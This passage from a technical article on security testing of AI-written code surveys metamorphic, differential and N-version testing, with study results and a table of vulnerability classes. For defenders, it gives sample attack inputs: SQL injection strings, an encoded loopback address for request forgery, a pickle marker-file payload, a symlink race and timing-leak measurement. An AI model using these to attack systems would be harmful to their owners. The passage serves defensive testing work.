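Four of the 14 flaws were in the evaluation only because MST-wi had already found them. Without those, it detected eight of ten. The catalogue also did not cover 23 of the 36 known flaws, so a team that ran MST-wi on these two systems would have missed most of the known flaws. Still, finding four new problems in widely used software is a good result, even though three concerned password settings rather than programming errors.

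Detection depended on the recordings as well as the relations. With only the crawler's recordings, MST-wi found nine of the 14. A few short handwritten scripts raised this to 12 by reaching features the crawler missed, such as a Jenkins job that the user has to cancel quickly.

Bayati Chaleshtari and colleagues also report a specificity of 99.81%, the share of harmless follow-up inputs that raised no alarm. MST-wi tries so many inputs that this still left 103 false alarms out of 55,174. Most occurred because the crawler had missed a link, so MST-wi wrongly treated a page as off limits to a user. These were easy to dismiss because the pages were obviously meant for all users. Specificity was calculated per input, and both applications contained real flaws, so it doesn't show how often MST-wi would flag a safe application.

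Speed is a practical limit. Three quarters of the relations finished in about three hours or less, but a few took more than 14 hours because they tried every combination of user, address and attack. *Scalable Metamorphic Testing Approach for Web System Security* (Bayati Chaleshtari, 2025) describes a way to group similar inputs and run a faster selection that is still varied enough to find the vulnerabilities. A team could run such a selection on each change and the whole catalogue less often.

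### Nine relations and a model that reads the code

MST-wi runs the application it tests. In *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing*, Peng, Wang and Zhu (2026) instead applied relations to AI-written code without running it. They gave 148 programming requests, five times each, to five open models small enough to run locally, which produced 3,700 snippets in Python and C. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to identify which of nine relations applied to each snippet and assess whether the code would satisfy them.

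| Flaw | Imagined change | Required result | Violations among snippets where the relation applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | add a condition that is always true | no more results than before | 11.5% |
| Cross-site scripting | insert a script into the input | the page shows it as text | 37.9% |
| Command injection | append a system command | no new process starts | 74.4% |
| Path traversal | add `../` to a path | the program denies access | 70.3% |
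| Missing authorisation | switch to an unauthorised user | the program rejects the request | 63.2% |
| Hard-coded credentials | none | the code contains no passwords or keys | 79.1% |
| Weak cryptography | substitute a weak algorithm | the program refuses or warns | 71.4% |
| Buffer overflow | exceed the buffer's size | the program checks the bounds | 47.7% |
| Integer overflow | exceed the largest integer | the program handles the overflow | 48.8% |

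Only the SQL injection relation compares two outputs. Most of the others describe an attack and the response it should get, so a tester could check them as ordinary properties with a single run. The credentials rule is a code inspection with no changed input. Looking for passwords in the code is worthwhile, but the rule's rate, the highest in the table, is not evidence for metamorphic testing. Bayati Chaleshtari and colleagues listed hard-coded credentials among the flaws that MST-wi can't find.

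Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported at least one violation in 68.8% of the snippets. Peng and colleagues also ran four static analysers, which together flagged 34.2%. Nobody established which snippets were vulnerable, so these figures don't show that the relations detect twice as many vulnerabilities. The extra alarms could be flaws that the analysers missed, false alarms by the model, or both.

False alarms could explain much of the difference. On average, about two relations applied to each snippet, and one violation was enough to flag it. If the model wrongly reported a violation in 10% of its judgments on safe code, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of safe snippets. The real error rate could be higher, since GPT-5.2 flagged about half of the safe cases when it judged source code for Le and colleagues, but that was a different model judging different code, so the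 figure can't be used to correct the 68.8%.

The figures for the static analysers are just as hard to interpret:

| Tool | Snippets flagged | Share of all 3,700 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 3 | 0.1% |
| Bandit | 45 | 1.2% |
| Semgrep | 90 | 2.4% |
| Flawfinder | 1,130 | 30.5% |
| All four together | 1,266 | 34.2% |

Flawfinder accounts for most of the combined total. It examines only C code, and flagged about two thirds of the 1,675 C snippets, mainly by looking for functions that programmers often misuse. It reported buffer overflows in 823 files, more than the 785 snippets that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged for the same flaw. Some of the calls Flawfinder flagged may have been safe. CodeQL's three alerts don't show that the code was safe, because CodeQL traces untrusted data through a program to a dangerous operation, and a short snippet may not contain the whole path.

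None of the analysers reported a missing authorisation check, and they flagged only 44 of the 651 snippets in which the model reported hard-coded credentials. A reader can confirm many of these cases quickly by looking for the password, though some may be harmless placeholders in example code. The model's report is useful as a list of places to check, but not as a count of vulnerabilities.

Peng and colleagues also found that flaws clustered, with 57% of the snippets flagged for weak cryptography also flagged for hard-coded credentials. A tester who confirms one of these flaws has good reason to look for the other. But the model evaluated all nine relations in one call, so a negative overall assessment of a snippet may have led it to report several violations.

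To measure the relations' detection and false alarm rates, researchers would need to run the vulnerable and repaired versions of many programs.

### Relations written by language models

People have written most relations by hand, but language models can now help. In *Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models*, Shin, Pastore and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT technical documents for four engineering programs made by Siemens. ChatGPT picked out sentences about inputs and outputs and rewrote them as 50 relations. Three engineers then rated the relations, some of them twice, giving 64 sets of ratings.

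| Statement about the relation | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is easy to understand | 49 | 12 | 3 |
| It captures something a tester should consider | 41 | 10 | 13 |
| It helps identify the expected output | 18 | 19 | 27 |

Most of the relations were sensible, but many were too general to use as oracles. One engineer found them useful mainly as reminders of what to test. Security relations can also be too general. "Changing the user should affect access" is true, but a test must specify the users, the request and the expected difference.

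Shin and colleagues also had ChatGPT translate ten of MST-wi's security relations from English into SMRL. Of the 138 statements it wrote, 107 were correct, which leaves about three errors per relation. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current models would probably make fewer coding errors. Better coding does not fix vague relations, though, because the documents may not contain the missing detail.

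A relation, like a property, can repeat a mistake from the code that the model read. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), a survey, describes this risk for generated tests in general. A model that reads the refactored file server might infer that appending characters to the directory name `files` must not change the server's decision. The new server satisfies this relation, since it accepts both `../files/x` and `../files-private/x`, but the safe old version violates it by refusing `../files-private/x`.

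Running each proposed relation on the old version and on copies with a protection deliberately removed exposes many of these mistakes. A person should still read the relation and its precondition before relying on it. Shin and colleagues argue that this takes less work than reviewing individual tests, because one approved relation can be used to check the program's behavior on many inputs.

### Changing the prompt or the program's text

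Researchers also use the term "metamorphic testing" when they change something other than a program's input. The tests then measure different things, so readers who see the term in a report on AI-written code should check what the tester changed.

| What the tester changes | What the tester compares | What a difference may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The program's input | two runs of the same program | a fault in that program |
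| The wording of the prompt | programs written from each wording | a fault in at least one of the programs |
| The program's text, but not its behaviour | a model's judgments of both texts | a judgment that depends on style |

*Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) checks a program by comparing it with programs written from reworded versions of the same prompt. GPT-4 wrote a program for each of 164 small tasks, then reworded each task description and wrote more programs from the new versions. Wang and Zhu ran all the programs for a task on the same generated inputs, usually about 20, and flagged the original if more than half of the others gave a different output on any input. This caught 18 of the 24 incorrect programs and wrongly flagged 12 of the 140 correct ones.

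The errors were functional, and the method is likely to do worse at detecting missing protections. Programs written by one model from reworded prompts could easily omit the same protection, as the six agents' versions of LocalAI's download function did. Zheng and colleagues describe the same limit in tests of models' factual answers, where a model that repeats a false claim in every wording passes a consistency check. Even if the programs differ in their protections, ordinary test inputs may not include the attack that would reveal the difference.

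One way to test a model that reviews code is to change a program's text without changing what the program does. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a literature review, gives the example of replacing a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop. If the model calls one version safe and the other vulnerable, at least one judgment is wrong. A team could try this on its own model judge, for example by renaming the variables in code known to be safe. It should first run both versions to confirm that they behave alike, because many published transformations of this kind accidentally changed what the code did, according to a study cited by Zheng and colleagues.

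Neither of these uses can replace testing the program itself with related inputs. A model may write consistent programs from ten wordings of a request, and a model judge may give the same verdict on ten versions of the code, even though the file server still opens `../files-private/x`.

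## Differential testing of old code against new

Property-based and metamorphic tests both need someone to write a rule. Differential testing instead compares the program with a second one. For a code change, that second program already exists as the version the agent started from.

### From compilers to certificates

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer maker DIGITAL used the method to test C compilers, which translate C code into programs a machine can run. Nobody could work out by hand what millions of randomly generated C programs should print, so McKeeman's system gave each program to several compilers and looked for cases in which the results differed, or in which a compiler crashed or never finished. A difference doesn't show which compiler is wrong, and most of the bugs were in the compilers DIGITAL was using for comparison.

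Random characters seldom got past a compiler's first step, so McKeeman defined seven levels of input, from random characters up to realistic C programs that print enough for differences to show. Some differences were harmless, because the C standard leaves certain results for each compiler to choose. To remove these, the system ran each suspicious program again with extra checks and discarded it if it broke the standard's rules. It then shrank the remaining programs from 500 or 600 lines to a few, much as Hypothesis shrinks a failing input. Shrinking could take 10,000 compilations.

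McKeeman also suggested comparing an old compiler with its replacement, and warned that this flags every changed result, including correct ones. Companies now do the same with other software. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes its use at Google.

The method proved useful for security in tests of libraries that implement TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. When a browser connects to a website, the TLS library has to check the site's certificate, a signed file used to prove the site's identity. If the library accepts a bad certificate, an attacker can impersonate the site. The rules for certificates are long and complicated, but the test suites of six such libraries contained only 9 to 64 certificates each.

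Brubaker, Jana and colleagues (2014), in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, collected 243,246 real certificates from the internet and randomly recombined their parts into 8,127,600 "frankencerts". The SSL/TLS libraries could read these, but many broke the rules for certificates. The researchers gave every frankencert to each library and grouped the disagreements by the combination of results. For example, one group might hold all the certificates that library A accepted and library B rejected with error 34. They found 208 combinations and, by reading the libraries' source code, traced them to 15 causes.

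Several of these were serious vulnerabilities. An organisation that issues certificates can authorise a company to issue its own, but only for the company's web addresses. GnuTLS, MatrixSSL and CyaSSL ignored that limit, so an attacker who took over the company's signing key could have impersonated any website to programs that used these libraries. GnuTLS also let an ordinary website issue certificates if the website's own certificate used an outdated format. None of the real certificate chains that Brubaker and colleagues had collected would have triggered this flaw, and GnuTLS's own tests contained no certificates in that format.

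One disagreement shows why testers shouldn't assume the majority is right. Most of the libraries rejected an arrangement of certificates that the standard allows. Only GnuTLS and MatrixSSL accepted it, and only GnuTLS applied the rule correctly, because MatrixSSL never checked the relevant limit.

### Comparing two versions of a program

The procedure for a code change has six steps:

1. **Build both versions.** They should have the same libraries, settings and data, so that any difference comes from the changed code. Keeping them in separate containers stops one from affecting the other.
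2. **Give them the same inputs.** A generator written for a property test will do. McKeeman points out that command-line options and configuration files are inputs too. The first time his team generated compiler options at random, they found a bug. The tester should also restore the starting data before each run, because a file that one run leaves behind could change the next.
3. **Record what happens.** This includes the output, the error messages, and side effects such as files opened, network addresses contacted and lines written to the log.
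4. **Remove random variation.** The tester can fix the clock and the random seed, then repeat any run that shows a difference. A difference that comes and goes may be noise, but it can also come from a real flaw that depends on timing, so it is worth keeping on a separate list.
5. **Shorten and group the differences.** One mistake can produce thousands of them, as the certificate tests showed.
6. **Decide which differences are acceptable.** This is the hardest step, and the one that most recent research addresses.

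The following code does this for the file server. `SEGMENTS` is the list of six path segments from the property test, and the two modules contain the old and new versions of `serve`.

```python
def observe(module, name):
    opened = []

    def fake_open(path, mode):
        opened.append(path)
        return io.BytesIO(b"")

    with patch.object(module, "open", fake_open, create=True):
        try:
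            module.serve(name)
            return "accepted", opened
        except PermissionError:
            return "refused", opened

groups = defaultdict(list)
for parts in itertools.product(SEGMENTS, repeat=3):
    name = "/".join(parts)
    old = observe(old_server, name)
    new = observe(new_server, name)
    if old != new:
        groups[old[0], new[0]].append(name)
```

The loop tries all 216 names that have three segments. Both versions accept 176 of them and open the same file, and both refuse 33. The new version accepts the other seven, such as `../files-private/report.txt`, which the old version refuses. All seven lead to the neighbouring directory or something inside it. The tester needs to investigate only one to find the cause.

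In a larger program, the differences will usually fall into several groups:

| Old version | New version | What it may mean for security |
|---|---|---|
| refuses | accepts | the change removed or weakened a check |
| accepts | accepts, with a different effect | the new code reads another file or prints a secret |
| refuses | refuses, with a different message | the new message reveals something or hides a serious problem |
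| accepts | refuses | the change broke a feature or added a protection |

The first row deserves attention first. Many protections work by refusing something, so code that loses one accepts what it used to refuse. Users are also unlikely to report the problem, because an ordinary user of the file server would never notice that it now accepts `../files-private/x`. In a pure refactor this row should be empty, so even one entry needs an explanation.

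The other groups can contain safety regressions too. Brubaker and colleagues found that Safari, and Chrome on Linux, warned about certificates that were both expired and from an untrusted issuer, but mentioned only the expiry. People often click past expiry warnings because they usually mean that an administrator forgot to renew the certificate. A test that recorded only whether the browser refused the certificate would have missed the incomplete warning.

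Differential testing can't detect a flaw that the old and new code share, as the PyMdown releases showed. It also can't detect an omission in an entirely new feature, such as file uploads. In both cases, the tester still needs a rule or a reference version.

When the change is a security fix, the tester should instead expect the two versions to differ on the attack input. The old version accepts it, and the new one should reject it. If both give the same result, the fix has failed.

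### Sorting regressions from intended changes

Most code changes are meant to alter behavior. In *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, Pradel (2025) examined 164 differences between old and new versions of popular Python libraries and judged 139 of them to be intended. A tool that reported every difference would therefore raise mostly false alarms.

Pradel's tool, Testora, uses the developers' own description of a change to sort the differences. A language model reads the change and writes up to 40 short tests, which Testora runs on both versions. If the outputs differ, Testora repeats the test to rule out chance and shortens it. The model then answers five questions:

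- Is the difference more than a detail such as formatting?
- Could randomness explain it?
- Does the test use only the library's public functions?
- Does it use them as the documentation intends?
- Does the difference match what the developer set out to do?

Testora asks a language model five questions and reports a regression only if all five answers indicate a regression. With GPT-4o-mini, it identified 60% of the unintended differences this way, and 58% of its reports were correct. With only one question, about the developer's intent, it identified 91% of them, but only 24% of its reports were correct.

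Those extra questions make sense for ordinary bugs, but some of them can hide regressions in a security test. Testora could dismiss the regression exposed by a request for `../files-private/x` because the request falls outside the file server's documented use. Testora also discards any test in which both versions raise an error, which would hide a new error message that reveals whether a private file exists. A tester who uses this method for security should remove both filters and accept more false alarms.

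*PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le et al., 2026) has the model write down the expected result before the test runs. The model reads the description of a change and writes assertions about what should stay the same, what should change and what is new. An assertion can refer to both versions of the code, so if a function should now return one more than before, the assertion is `new_f(x) == old_f(x) + 1`. PatchGuru runs the assertions, adds harder cases if they all pass, and has a model review any failure.

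Assertions about how the new version should behave can reveal that a change didn't do what it was meant to, which a plain comparison of the two versions would miss. Developers of the Python library Marshmallow changed its URL validator to accept URLs that begin with `file:`. Both versions rejected the same URLs when they began with `FILE:`, so Testora found no difference. PatchGuru had an assertion that the new version should accept them, and the assertion failed.

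In another case, the old version of the machine-learning library Keras raised an error when two pieces of data had mismatched lengths, and the new version silently accepted them. PatchGuru caught this because its assertion required both versions to reject such data. A lost security check would look the same in the results, though this change wasn't a security flaw.

Le-Cong and colleagues ran PatchGuru and Testora on 400 changes that developers had already reviewed and accepted. PatchGuru gave 39 warnings, 24 of them correct, and Testora gave 22, seven of them correct. Seven of PatchGuru's correct warnings concerned a misleading description of the change rather than a fault in the code. The other 17 were code bugs, which is a good result for changes that had passed review.

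PatchGuru treats the old version as correct, so if an assertion fails on that version, PatchGuru counts it as the model's mistake and has it rewritten. Suppose the old file server already had the faulty path check, and the model wrote an assertion that both versions must refuse `../files-private/x`. PatchGuru would reject the assertion that exposed the flaw. In security work, a person should look at every assertion that fails on the old version.

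The most recent of these tools is ORION, the method that Fu and colleagues tried on 77 regressions and 77 clean changes. It checks a change in four stages:

1. **Intent.** A model summarises what the developers want to change and whether older uses should keep working. ORION also finds the functions the change touches and looks for risky patterns, such as a new default value or a different type of error.
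2. **Expected behaviour.** For each important function, the model lists what must stay the same and what should change.
3. **Tests.** The model writes up to 24 tests from these lists. ORION checks which entries have no test and adds up to 40 more tests to cover them.
4. **Comparison.** ORION runs every test on both versions. Fixed rules settle the clear cases. For the rest, a model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a new error violates something on the list of preserved behaviour. One confirmed regression is enough to flag the whole change.

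For example, a developer changed yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, to check that a video's address still worked before downloading it. The check used the wrong kind of address, so it failed for working videos too. A tool guided only by the purpose of the change would test broken addresses. ORION's list of preserved behaviour included the requirement that working videos still download, and the test for it passed on the old version and failed on the new one.

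When Fu and colleagues skipped the lists and had the model write tests directly from the code change, the share of regressions detected fell from 64% to 26%.

### What the scores mean

Fu and colleagues compared several tools on those 154 changes. They summarise each result with an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged changes that really contain a regression. Recall is another name for the detection rate. If TP is the number of regressions flagged, FP the number of clean changes flagged and FN the number of regressions missed, then:

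**F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)**

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1. In its best result, ORION flagged 49 regressions and 34 clean changes and missed 28 regressions, so its F1 is 98/160, or 0.61. The counts in this table are derived from the published precision and recall, and the last row is a calculation for comparison.

| Tool | Model | Regressions flagged (of 77) | Clean changes flagged (of 77) | Precision | F1 |
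|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49 | 34 | 59% | 0.61 |
| ORION | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 29 | 59% | 0.56 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 13 | 71% | 0.52 |
| Testora | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 16 | 53% | 0.32 |
| Codex | a GPT-5-series model | 14 | 10 | 58% | 0.28 |
| Flagging every change | none | 77 | 77 | 50% | 0.67 |

A tool that flagged every change would be useless, but it would have the highest F1. F1 does not count clean changes that a tool correctly leaves alone, and half of the changes in this benchmark contain a regression, so a tool can flag everything and still score well. The two middle columns are a better guide. ORION found the most regressions, while Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms. Which is better depends on how much time a team has to investigate alarms and how much harm a missed regression could do.

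ORION's detection rate may also be somewhat inflated. Fu and colleagues examined the 49 regressions it had flagged and found only 38 where the evidence matched the problem developers had reported. In the other 11, ORION may have flagged the right change for an unrelated reason. Its F1 score also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

PatchGuru can check only changes to a single function, and it finished its analysis on just 33 of the 154 changes. Twelve of those 33 contained a regression. With DeepSeek-V3.2, PatchGuru and ORION each found only two of the twelve. PatchGuru wrongly flagged five of the 21 clean changes, and ORION flagged six. This sample is too small to rank the tools.

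Le-Cong and colleagues compared PatchGuru with Codex's review feature, running both on the small model GPT-5-mini. Codex found the problem in 12 of the 24 changes where PatchGuru had found one. This comparison favours PatchGuru because it includes only changes where PatchGuru succeeded. On 40 of the other changes, Codex gave 23 warnings, of which two were correct. Those two identified bugs that PatchGuru had missed, so a team could benefit from using both tools.

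Fu and colleagues ran ORION on 1,459 recently accepted changes to four projects, and it gave 28 warnings. Nine no longer applied because later changes had altered the code. The researchers examined the other 19 and found nine likely bugs, eight of which the projects' maintainers confirmed.

ORION raised alarms much less often on these 1,459 changes than on the benchmark, where it flagged 44% of clean changes. At that rate, it would have given more than 600 warnings here. Fu and colleagues don't explain the difference, so a team should measure the false alarm rate on its own code before relying on either figure. Nobody knows how many regressions the changes contained, so the study can't show how many ORION missed.

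None of these studies measured how well a tool detects lost protections. The nine bugs that ORION found were wrong results, unexpected errors and compatibility problems. Fu and colleagues note that ORION can miss faults involving remote services, caches or complicated stored data, all of which are common in code that controls access.

An intended change can still be unsafe. Earlier versions of GnuTLS checked whether the owner of a certificate was allowed to use it for a website. The GnuTLS team removed the checks because some developers whose certificates had the wrong settings complained. Brubaker and colleagues explain that an attacker who stole a key meant only for signing a company's software could then use it to impersonate the company's website. Comparing the two versions would have immediately revealed the newly accepted certificates, but a tool that checks only whether the developers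 intended a change would have approved it. Testers should therefore also ask what an attacker could do with each input that the old version rejected and the new one accepts.

### When there is no old version

If an agent writes a program from scratch, a tester can compare it with other programs written from the same specification. This works only if the programs don't all have the same error. Engineers have studied for decades whether separately written programs share errors, because N-version programming depends on the answer. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority's output.

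The idea is attractive if the versions fail independently. Suppose each of two programs gives a wrong answer on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. But both may fail on the same one in 1,000 if the failures come from the same misunderstanding, in which case the second program adds nothing.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 programs, written at two universities from one specification for a missile defence task, on a million random inputs each. Programs often failed on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption did not hold for this problem. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight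 and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed their work.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists several causes of shared errors: common readings of an unclear specification, similar designs and similar ways of reasoning. All of these could apply to code written by language models, especially when the same model writes several programs.

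*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Groups of three programs that voted on each answer were more reliable on average than single programs. So AI-written versions differ enough for comparing them to be useful, at least when the specification defines what the program must do.

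Missing protections are a harder case because the specification often doesn't mention them. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, none of the six models produced a working, secure solution for 252 tasks, compared with about 107 expected if the models had failed independently. Part of the difference arises because some tasks are harder than others for every model. Whatever the reason, the tester has no secure version to compare against for those 252 tasks.

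Comparing programs' outputs is less vulnerable to shared mistakes than taking a majority vote. If five of six programs allow an attack, a vote accepts it, but a comparison still shows a difference, and the tester can find out that the sixth program was right. The tester should therefore investigate every disagreement rather than accept the majority's answer. A comparison misses the flaw only when all the programs share it or none of the inputs is an attack.

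Programs with different origins are less likely to share a mistake. *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful* (Chong, Yao and Neamtiu, 2024) compared code by GPT-4o, now an old model, with established human-written code for the same tasks. One task was to create a graph (a network of connected points) of a given size. The human-written version stopped if the size was negative, but GPT-4o's version didn't check for this. Running both with a size of −1 could reveal the missing check even if nobody had written a rule about negative numbers. Human code is an imperfect reference, though, since some of the human-written programs in the study also failed on unusual inputs.

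If the file server had no old version, a tester could compare it with the file-serving function of a well-established web framework. The two might handle harmless names such as `reports/../report.txt` differently, because some programs refuse such names as a precaution. The tester should first examine the names that the framework refuses and the new server accepts.

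## Which vulnerability classes each method can detect

A test can detect a flaw only if the flaw changes something the test records. The refactored file server opens a file it shouldn't, so a test that records opened files can catch it. Other flaws change who can read a record or how long a response takes, and a few change nothing a tester would notice by running the program. The table matches twelve vulnerability classes with the methods and oracles that suit them. The pairings are based on what each kind of flaw changes, not on an experiment comparing the methods.

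| Class | Observable symptom | Best-suited method | Oracle | What hides the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | the program reads or writes outside a buffer | fuzzing or property-based | sanitizer | inputs that the program rejects early |
| Injection | input runs as part of a query, page or command | property-based or metamorphic | a harmless marker command, or extra search results | attack text that doesn't fit the query |
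| Path handling | the program opens a file outside its directory | property-based or differential | a record of opened files | no links, absolute paths or similar names among the inputs |
| Unsafe deserialisation | loading data creates an unexpected object or runs code | property-based | a list of permitted types, or a marker file | test files that hold only ordinary data |
| Server-side request forgery | the server contacts a forbidden address | property-based or differential | a record of outgoing connections | redirects, and unusual spellings of an address |
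| Access control | a user reads or changes something without the right to | metamorphic or differential, with several users | a stated policy, or a comparison between users | tests that log in as only one user |
| Information exposure | public output depends on a secret | metamorphic | two runs with different secrets | empty passwords in the test data |
| Resource exhaustion | time or memory grows much faster than the input | metamorphic | a limit on growth | short inputs |
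| Timing leaks | response time depends on a secret | metamorphic, with many repeats | a statistical test | random variation in timing |
| Race conditions | simultaneous requests have an effect that separate ones could not | property-based, with forced timing | a comparison with requests run one at a time | a very short window for the attack |
| Weak cryptography | often none | inspection of the code | a list of permitted algorithms | output that looks random either way |
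| Hard-coded secrets | usually none | inspection of the code | patterns that match known kinds of key | unusual keys or surrounding text |

### Flaws that show in a single run

A program that reads past the end of a buffer often continues with whatever bytes it finds there, and its output may look normal. A sanitizer puts forbidden memory around each buffer and stops the program when the program touches that memory. This makes memory errors the easiest class to test, but reaching the faulty code can still be hard. An image reader, for example, may reject a file with a wrong checksum before reading the rest, so the test generator should recalculate the checksum after altering the file. A sanitizer can also miss a read that skips past the forbidden memory and lands in another buffer.

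To detect injection, a tester can submit text containing a harmless command, such as one that creates an empty file, and then check whether the file exists. The text has to fit the place where the program inserts it. If a query puts the user's input between quotation marks, `' OR '1'='1` may work. If the query expects a bare number, that text only causes an error, and the tester needs something like `5 OR 1=1`. A test generator should produce both forms.

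A test for unsafe deserialisation needs a hostile file. In Python's pickle format, a saved object can name a function for the program to call when it loads the file, so the tester can prepare an object that makes an unsafe program create a marker file. But this attack can fail even when the code is unsafe, for example because the test machine lacks a library that the attack uses. Testing whether the program creates only permitted types of object covers more attacks.

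A test for server-side request forgery should record every connection the server makes. Checking the text of the address is not enough, because `http://2130706433/` is another way to write `http://127.0.0.1/`, the server's address for itself. An allowed website can also redirect the server to a forbidden one, so the test must keep recording after the first connection. Similarly, a test for path handling should record every file the server opens.

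### Flaws that need a policy or a comparison

A page that shows an invoice looks the same whether or not the user is allowed to see it. If the team has written down who may see what, a test can check each response against that policy. Machine-readable policies seem to be rare. Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2026) write in *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* that they have never encountered a formal access policy in a REST API, the most common kind of interface between programs and web services.

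Testers can detect some vulnerabilities without a policy. RESTler, a fuzzer for REST APIs, has four general security rules. The survey *Testing RESTful APIs* (2022) gives one as an example, that nobody may access a deleted record. *MINER* (2023) explains that a fuzzer checks this by creating a record, deleting it and requesting it again. The fuzzer reports a violation unless the server answers with an error code such as 404 ("not found"). Another of RESTler's rules prohibits users from accessing records that other users created. Sahin and colleagues object that this rule is too strict for many applications, since administrators, forum moderators and parents who share a child's records have good reasons to see other people's data.

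They added rules of their own to EvoMaster, another fuzzer, which look for contradictions in how an application treats its users. The fuzzer needs logins for at least two users but no description of their rights. It reports a likely flaw in cases such as these:

- a user may not delete a record but can overwrite it
- the server refuses a logged-in user but gives the same record to somebody with no login
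- somebody with no login can change or delete an existing record

Sahin and colleagues tried the rules on 52 APIs and found security problems in several. They accept that some alarms will be false, because an unusual policy can look like a contradiction.

The first two rules work only if the application refuses some requests. If an agent removes every permission check that applies to logged-in users, the server treats them all alike and the tester has no contradiction to find. When testing a code change, the tester can catch this by sending each user's requests to both the old and new versions and investigating any request that only the new version accepts.

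Detecting information exposure also requires a comparison in most cases, as with the password in syft's reports. The test data must contain a distinctive secret, because a test can't detect a leaked password if the password is empty. Some exposures can be detected in a single run. For example, one of EvoMaster's rules looks for error messages that include a stack trace, which is a list of the functions that were running when the program failed. An attacker can use a stack trace to learn how the program works.

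Tests can detect resource exhaustion vulnerabilities by measuring how a program's running time grows with the length of its input. The search pattern `(a+)+$` can divide a run of *n* letters "a" into groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, which is 512 for ten letters, 524,288 for 20 and about 537 million for 30. If the text ends in a different character, such as an exclamation mark, some programs try every way before reporting no match. A test that uses only short inputs would miss the problem, but a tester can require that doubling the input never makes the program more than, say, five times slower. Going from ten letters to 20 multiplies the number of ways by 1,024, so this test fails long before the program becomes unusable.

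Timing leaks are harder to measure because the differences are tiny. Suppose a refactor replaces Python's `hmac.compare_digest`, which checks a token without revealing where a mismatch occurs, with an ordinary `==`. Both give the same answers, so functional tests pass. But `==` can stop at the first difference, and a guess with the right beginning may then take slightly longer, which could help an attacker work out the token piece by piece. The tester times two groups of wrong guesses, one sharing the first half of the token and the other wrong from the start, in random order. If each group has *n* measurements, with averages *m*₁ and *m*₂ and standard deviation *s*, a standard test calculates:

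**t = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / (*s*√(2/*n*))**

With a real difference of 5 nanoseconds and a standard deviation of 100, a thousand measurements per group give a *t* of about 1.1, which often occurs by chance. With 16,200 per group, *t* is about 4.5, which almost never occurs by chance. The open-source tool dudect applies this kind of test to functions written in C. A test on a quiet machine may still miss a leak that appears only on another processor.

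Race conditions depend on the order of events, and both versions of the file server contain one because `serve` checks a path before opening it. An attacker who can write to `/srv/files` could request a harmless file and, just after the check, replace it with a symbolic link to `/etc/passwd`. The window may last only microseconds, so an ordinary test would almost never hit it. The tester can force the timing by replacing `open` with a function that makes the swap and then opens the file. Comparing the old and new servers would not detect the race, since the attack works on both.

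When several requests change the same data, the tester can compare the result of sending them simultaneously with the result of sending them one at a time. If two customers spend the same gift card at once and both succeed, the result is wrong, because one at a time, the second request would have failed whichever customer went first.

### Flaws that leave the output unchanged

Suppose an agent replaces `secrets.token_hex(16)`, which makes unpredictable session tokens, with code that picks 32 hexadecimal digits using Python's `random` module. The new tokens look the same, but an attacker who collects enough output from `random` can predict later output. Searching the changed code for `random` finds the problem quickly. A test can also find it, but only if the tester already suspects it. The test gives `random` the same seed before each of two runs and fails if the tokens match, since secure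 tokens would still differ.

Some cryptographic flaws do affect what a program accepts. For example, a program that checks digital signatures too loosely can accept a forged one. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (2026), researchers had a language model produce 1,500 altered descriptions of a common signature format within 24 hours, and used them to generate test signatures. These reproduced 10 of 13 categories of violation, including all five that allow forgery. Generated inputs are therefore well suited to testing the code that checks signatures, though the choice of algorithm is better checked by inspection.

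A password written into the code usually has no effect on the output either, so teams look for such secrets with scanners that search for the patterns of known keys. To test this kind of scanner, Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated keys from a scanner's own patterns and placed them in different surroundings, such as a configuration file or a function call. This is a metamorphic test because a key is still a key after it is moved. Mishra's own open-source scanner detected at least 99.76% of the keys in ten kinds of surroundings, but only 52.33% when the key ended in a hyphen. The project passed all 2,054 of its tests because none covered such a key.

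Mishra's first repair to the security tool looked plausible but made two of its rules fail completely on a case they had handled before. Rerunning the same generated tests exposed this safety regression, and a later repair passed all the tests.

### Measuring reach with planted faults

A tester can use mutation testing to find out which vulnerability classes a test suite covers, by planting known faults and counting how many the suite catches. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) gives the usual terms: a mutant is a copy of the program with a small change, the tests kill it if they reveal a difference from the original, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. A security mutant is a deliberate safety regression because the change weakens a protection.

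A tester could plant these four vulnerabilities in the old file server. The property test is the earlier one that joins two path segments, and the test directory contains no symbolic links.

| Planted fault | Project's three tests | Property test |
|---|---|---|
| delete the path check | catch it | catches it |
| compare paths as text | miss it | catches it |
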